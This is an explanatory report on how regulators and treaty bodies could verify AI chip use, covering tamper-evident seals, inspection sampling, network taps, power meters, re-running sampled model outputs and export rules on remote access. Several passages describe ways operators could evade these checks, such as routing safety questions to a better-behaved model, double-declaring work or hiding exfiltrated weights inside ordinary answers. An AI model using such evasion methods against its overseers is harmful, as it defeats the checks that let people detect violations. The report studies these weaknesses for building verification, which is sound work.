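### When the holder is the suspect

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can undermine these attestations with inexpensive equipment. Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

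That limit is reasonable for a commercial cloud, because the company that owns the servers locks the building and vets its staff, and the customers who share a server never touch it. SGX.Fail likewise noted that people who rented servers from a cloud company could not have exploited the Secret Network flaw, but that the company's administrators plausibly could have.

In AI governance, the party holding the hardware is often the one under suspicion. If a regulator asks a company whether it exceeded a limit on training, or a treaty body asks a government, the answer comes from a machine in that party's own building. A valid signature then shows only that either the report is true or the holder has tampered with the hardware. The signature alone is weaker evidence when tampering is cheaper, and a company with a billion-dollar data centre could easily afford even expensive laboratory equipment.

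Manufacturers could build more resistant hardware, such as the tamper-proof enclosures in the FlexHEG proposal. But a determined state can spend years looking for a way in, and nobody can test an enclosure against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

### Evidence of tampering, and someone to look for it

The best reply is that the hardware only has to show afterwards that somebody attacked it. Such hardware is called tamper-evident, whereas tamper-proof hardware is meant to defeat every attack. For example, an inspector can see that a seal on a server is broken, even though the seal does not keep anyone out. Ansari recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors use, for AI hardware.

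Inspectors would not have to open every server. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and inspectors choose 300 servers at random. If the owner has tampered with *k* servers, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 12,500)^*k*

| GPUs giving false reports | Servers with evidence of tampering | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
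| 10,000 | 1,250 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 95% |
| 100 | 13 | 27% |

One inspection would almost certainly reveal an attempt to hide a large training run, but it would probably miss the 100 GPUs that could run several hundred agents for a cyberattack. Inspection therefore protects much better against large projects than against small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It also warns that states could probably circumvent the technical checks until researchers solve several open problems.

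The calculation depends on three conditions. First, each chip needs its own key, and the verifier must be able to notice if one key is used to sign for several chips. SGX's anonymous signatures would not allow this. Second, tampering must leave a mark that the owner cannot repair before the inspectors arrive, which ordinary servers do not guarantee. Third, inspectors would need to witness repairs or fit new seals after them, because technicians have to open servers to replace broken parts. Otherwise a large data centre would always have many broken seals with innocent explanations.

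Evidence of tampering also does little to protect a secret. If someone extracts a closed model's weights, a broken seal may identify the culprit, but it can't make the weights secret again, just as Secret Network could not make its past transactions private again. Tamper evidence works better for rules on training or total computing capacity, where a government that discovers cheating can still impose a penalty or withdraw from an agreement.

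A law, an export licence or a sales contract can give inspectors the right to enter commercial data centres. Inspection may also be possible in offices and factories that host a few AI servers. Inspecting a rival country's data centres requires that country's consent. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides physically secure, so that neither controls the checking hardware alone.

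Personal computers are the hardest case. Inspecting them would mean entering people's homes, usually without any reason to suspect the owner. Seals would also be of little use, since people open their PCs to add memory or replace a graphics card, and anyone with something to hide could buy a second-hand machine that no inspector knew about.

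## Checking AI use from outside the chip

Most of the mechanisms so far rely on the AI chip to report accurately on itself. A verifier, such as a regulator or another party to a treaty, could instead monitor the chip from outside without trusting it, using separate equipment that both sides have examined. Such equipment could work with chips already in use, whoever made them.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for agreements on large-scale AI. Each could in principle expose a violation even if the other five failed:

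1. *Security features in the chip.* The chip signs records of the code, models and data it used. This gives the closest view of its work, but a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.
2. *Network taps.* Devices on the cables copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers, and the verifier compares it with the work the operator declared.
3. *Analog sensors.* Meters record physical quantities such as power and temperature. The verifier uses them to estimate how much the chips did, and re-runs part of the declared work to check that it is genuine.
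4. *Whistleblower programmes.* Employees report violations confidentially. To hide who spoke up, the company could have to send all relevant staff on equally long visits to an office that the verifier controls.
5. *Interviews.* Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions.
6. *National intelligence.* Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, which need no cooperation from the other side.

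The last three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, not counting the people who build and maintain data centres. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

### Recording traffic between servers

A tap would collect the most useful information from the links between chips in the same server, but those links carry around a terabyte a second, and their designs are often proprietary. Links between servers are slower, at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to modify. Even at that speed, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples.

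Working out from those samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. Confidential computing adds to the difficulty because the tap then records encrypted data. The operator would have to share the encryption keys with a secured machine or turn the encryption off.

Operators would also worry that a tap might spy on them. Both sides could therefore agree on one simple, public design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep all of them off the internet.

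Inference on a single server produces much less traffic. An H200 that generates 7,000 tokens a second sends out about 30 kilobytes of text a second, so the same drive could hold a year of answers. But the tap would record none of the calculation and could not show which model wrote the answers. It would reveal more if the model were divided between GPUs and Groq LPUs, because the intermediate results that cross between the racks depend on the model's weights. For Llama 3 70B, these results amount to 2.6 megabytes per token.

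### Power, heat and unexplained chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a way to find work that the operator left out of its declaration. This method needs a figure for the total amount of computing, which sensors could provide without relying on the operator's records.

The simplest version uses electricity meters to establish when the chips were on. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed, assuming that the operator ran them efficiently. This assumption is a problem because chips can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their peak, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite.

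Inference can cover nearly that whole range. In the earlier H200 example, a billion tokens take about 4,100 chip-hours if each chip serves one user at a time, but only 40 if it serves 200 at once. An operator who served 200 at once could claim to have served them one at a time, and secretly use the other 4,060 chip-hours to generate 100 billion more tokens. To prevent this, the operator would have to declare which requests each chip processed together. A tap that recorded when the tokens left the building could help confirm the declaration.

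Another version estimates the number of operations from the power the chips use. This is easier for inference than for training, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, and a power meter cannot distinguish the repeats from new work. But chips also use power to move data, and their efficiency changes with temperature, so the same power reading can fit several jobs. The effect of temperature is one reason to measure heat as well.

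The verifier could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared job produces on a reference machine. An operator might be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its power pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out how practical this is.

One sensor per chip would give the most precise results but require millions of sensors. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Either way, compute accounting suits rules under which a small undeclared share of computing does little harm.

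### Re-running a sample of answers

The verifier can check that the declared work is genuine by repeating some of it on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that neither side can secretly control. The verifier supplies and runs the machines. The operator guards the building, limits what data leaves it and checks that nobody carries out a storage device.

Suppose a company declares that one approved model wrote all the answers from its data centre. A check could work like this:

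1. For each answer, the company saves the prompt, the output, the model version, the settings and the random seed. A seed is the starting number from which a program generates its apparently random choices.
2. The company sends the verifier a hash of each record, so it can no longer change the records unnoticed.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The company loads the matching records and the model's weights onto the trusted cluster, which confirms that the records match their hashes.
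5. The cluster runs the model on the chosen prompts and compares its results with the saved ones.
6. The verifier learns whether the sample passed, but does not see the prompts or weights.

The verifier must choose only after receiving the hashes, since otherwise the company could prepare honest records for just those answers. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

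chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks a sample of 300 will catch at least one false record 95% of the time, however many answers the company produced. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier would need a sample of 3,000 for the same chance.

Re-running is fast because the cluster already has the complete answers and can process their tokens in parallel, as in prefill. One H200 at full speed would need about 21 seconds to process 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each from the 70-billion-parameter model, while generating them one at a time would take 72 minutes.

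A dishonest company could try to defeat the check by declaring code that hands safety questions to a better-behaved model. The cluster can make this harder by comparing intermediate results as well as the final text. A company could also declare the same work twice to account for chip-hours it spent on something else, so the verifier should look for near-duplicates.

The check requires the company to store customers' prompts for at least a few days, but some AI services promise to keep nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own records and exempting small ones. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

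### Why honest answers can differ

Because of rounding, two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different answers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different types of chip split long sums differently, and the order may change even on one chip when it serves more users. These tiny differences can change which token the model outputs next when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

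Horace He and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers made the chip do its sums in the same order however many requests it was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

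That solution works when the operator and the verifier use the same hardware and software. For exact agreement between different chips, Baker and colleagues suggest using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, and agreeing on how to round the remaining steps. The operator would have to convert the model to this format, and the conversion might not make the model faster.

Other researchers allow small differences and check whether they are too large to have an innocent cause. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Jack Min Ong and colleagues had the operator save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's intermediate results for every 32 tokens. In their tests across several types of GPU, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

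*DiFR* (Adam Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the output and the random seed. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish the declared model's answers from those of a version compressed to four bits. Given one answer from each, it rated the compressed model's answer as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

These results make sampled re-running the most promising of the outside checks for inference. To extend it to LPUs or Ascends, a verifier would first have to measure how far honest answers from those chips differ from its own. A verifier who did not trust a foreign chip could imitate it in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as long. At that rate, the 21 seconds of work for 300 answers would become about 59 hours.

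Re-running can also help keep a closed model's weights from leaking. Scher and Thiergart think a promising way to monitor all copies of a model is to keep its weights inside one data centre and watch that data centre closely. Through a link that carries 30 kilobytes a second, 70 gigabytes of weights would take 27 days to leave. A thief could hide the weights in what look like ordinary answers, but re-running would reveal answers that the model should not have given. Roy Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that such a check could slow this kind of theft more than 200-fold on a model with 30 billion parameters, a slowdown that would turn the 27 days into almost 15 years.

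### Recognising a job by its power use and traffic

Workload classification requires less from the operator. A program estimates what kind of job is running from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. Accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud providers, and as of April 2026 researchers had not systematically tested it on training deliberately disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was tested on disguised training, with much weaker results on the hardest cases.

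Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying jobs from power use and similar measurements will be difficult when the operator is a state. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples of the operator's real jobs.

Inspectors can learn even less from power readings alone. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can draw just as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. If monitoring wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 ordinary computing sites, inspectors would make 50 unnecessary visits, compared with five at 0.5%.

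Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use against harmful inference, because it could detect that a chip was running a language model but not what the user wanted the model for.

### Rules for data centres and their customers

Governments can also regulate the companies that run the chips. Until November 2026, US export controls mostly applied only to the physical chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad even if export controls prevented it from buying them.

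The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, which sets a limit of 12 million TPP, closes much of this gap. Besides Chinese companies, it covers customers based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of networked data centres that work together. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers chips already in a data centre if the operator later transfers them to a use above the limit. Data centres that were already providing computing above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case.

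A limit of 12 million TPP restricts training much more than inference. The limit is equivalent to 758 H200s, which would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. But the same chips could produce 5.3 million tokens a second from the 70-billion-parameter model, enough to generate the criminal group's billion tokens in about three minutes. Several unconnected data centres could each stay just below the limit while serving the same customer. H20s apparently would not count towards the limit, because they fall outside the general chip thresholds.

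The rule depends on knowing who the customer is, so data centres and chip exporters are expected to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single cloud company, which can ask for the names of a customer's owners and key staff and the purpose of the work. But a customer can divide its work among several companies or rent through an intermediary. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips.

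Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. Somebody would have to combine the companies' totals to catch a customer who used several of them.

### Smaller sites are harder to find

Racks of inference accelerators need power, cooling and network connections, as racks of GPUs do, so the outside methods can still apply to them. The verifier would have to prepare more, because each type of chip needs its own reference measurements for power and rounding.

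Finding the site may be harder. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 of these GPUs use around 125 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 13 servers that could run 600 agents for a cyberattack need only about 130 kilowatts, no more than some supermarkets use. Satellite images would be unlikely to reveal them. The servers would not have to be in the same building, since each one can run its own copies of the model and needs no fast link to the others.

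Scher and Thiergart think that verifiers may need to monitor sites with around 5,000 chips, in case several such sites secretly train a model together. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues similarly propose checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. This suits chips that manufacturers sell by the rack to a few large customers better than cards sold singly, and a random sample would probably miss a site with only 100 chips.

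### What remains for personal devices

None of these methods works for a model running on a personal phone or computer. There is no network link between servers to tap, no company declaring its work, and no cloud provider to identify the user. A gaming PC's power use looks much the same whether it is running AI or a game.

The last practical point of control is the developer's decision to release the weights. Before releasing them, the developer can test what the model will do with its safety training removed. If the results are alarming, the developer can withhold the weights, wait until defences are ready, or train a version without the dangerous knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried the last option in *Deep Ignorance*, removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of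 further training on the missing material, but they could still use such information if it was in the prompt. These precautions also achieve little if another developer publishes an equally capable model.

After a model is released, the remaining safeguards are at the point of harm, where they work no matter which computer ran the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request. Banks can delay suspicious transfers. Software companies can deliver security fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which would have left fewer targets for GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.
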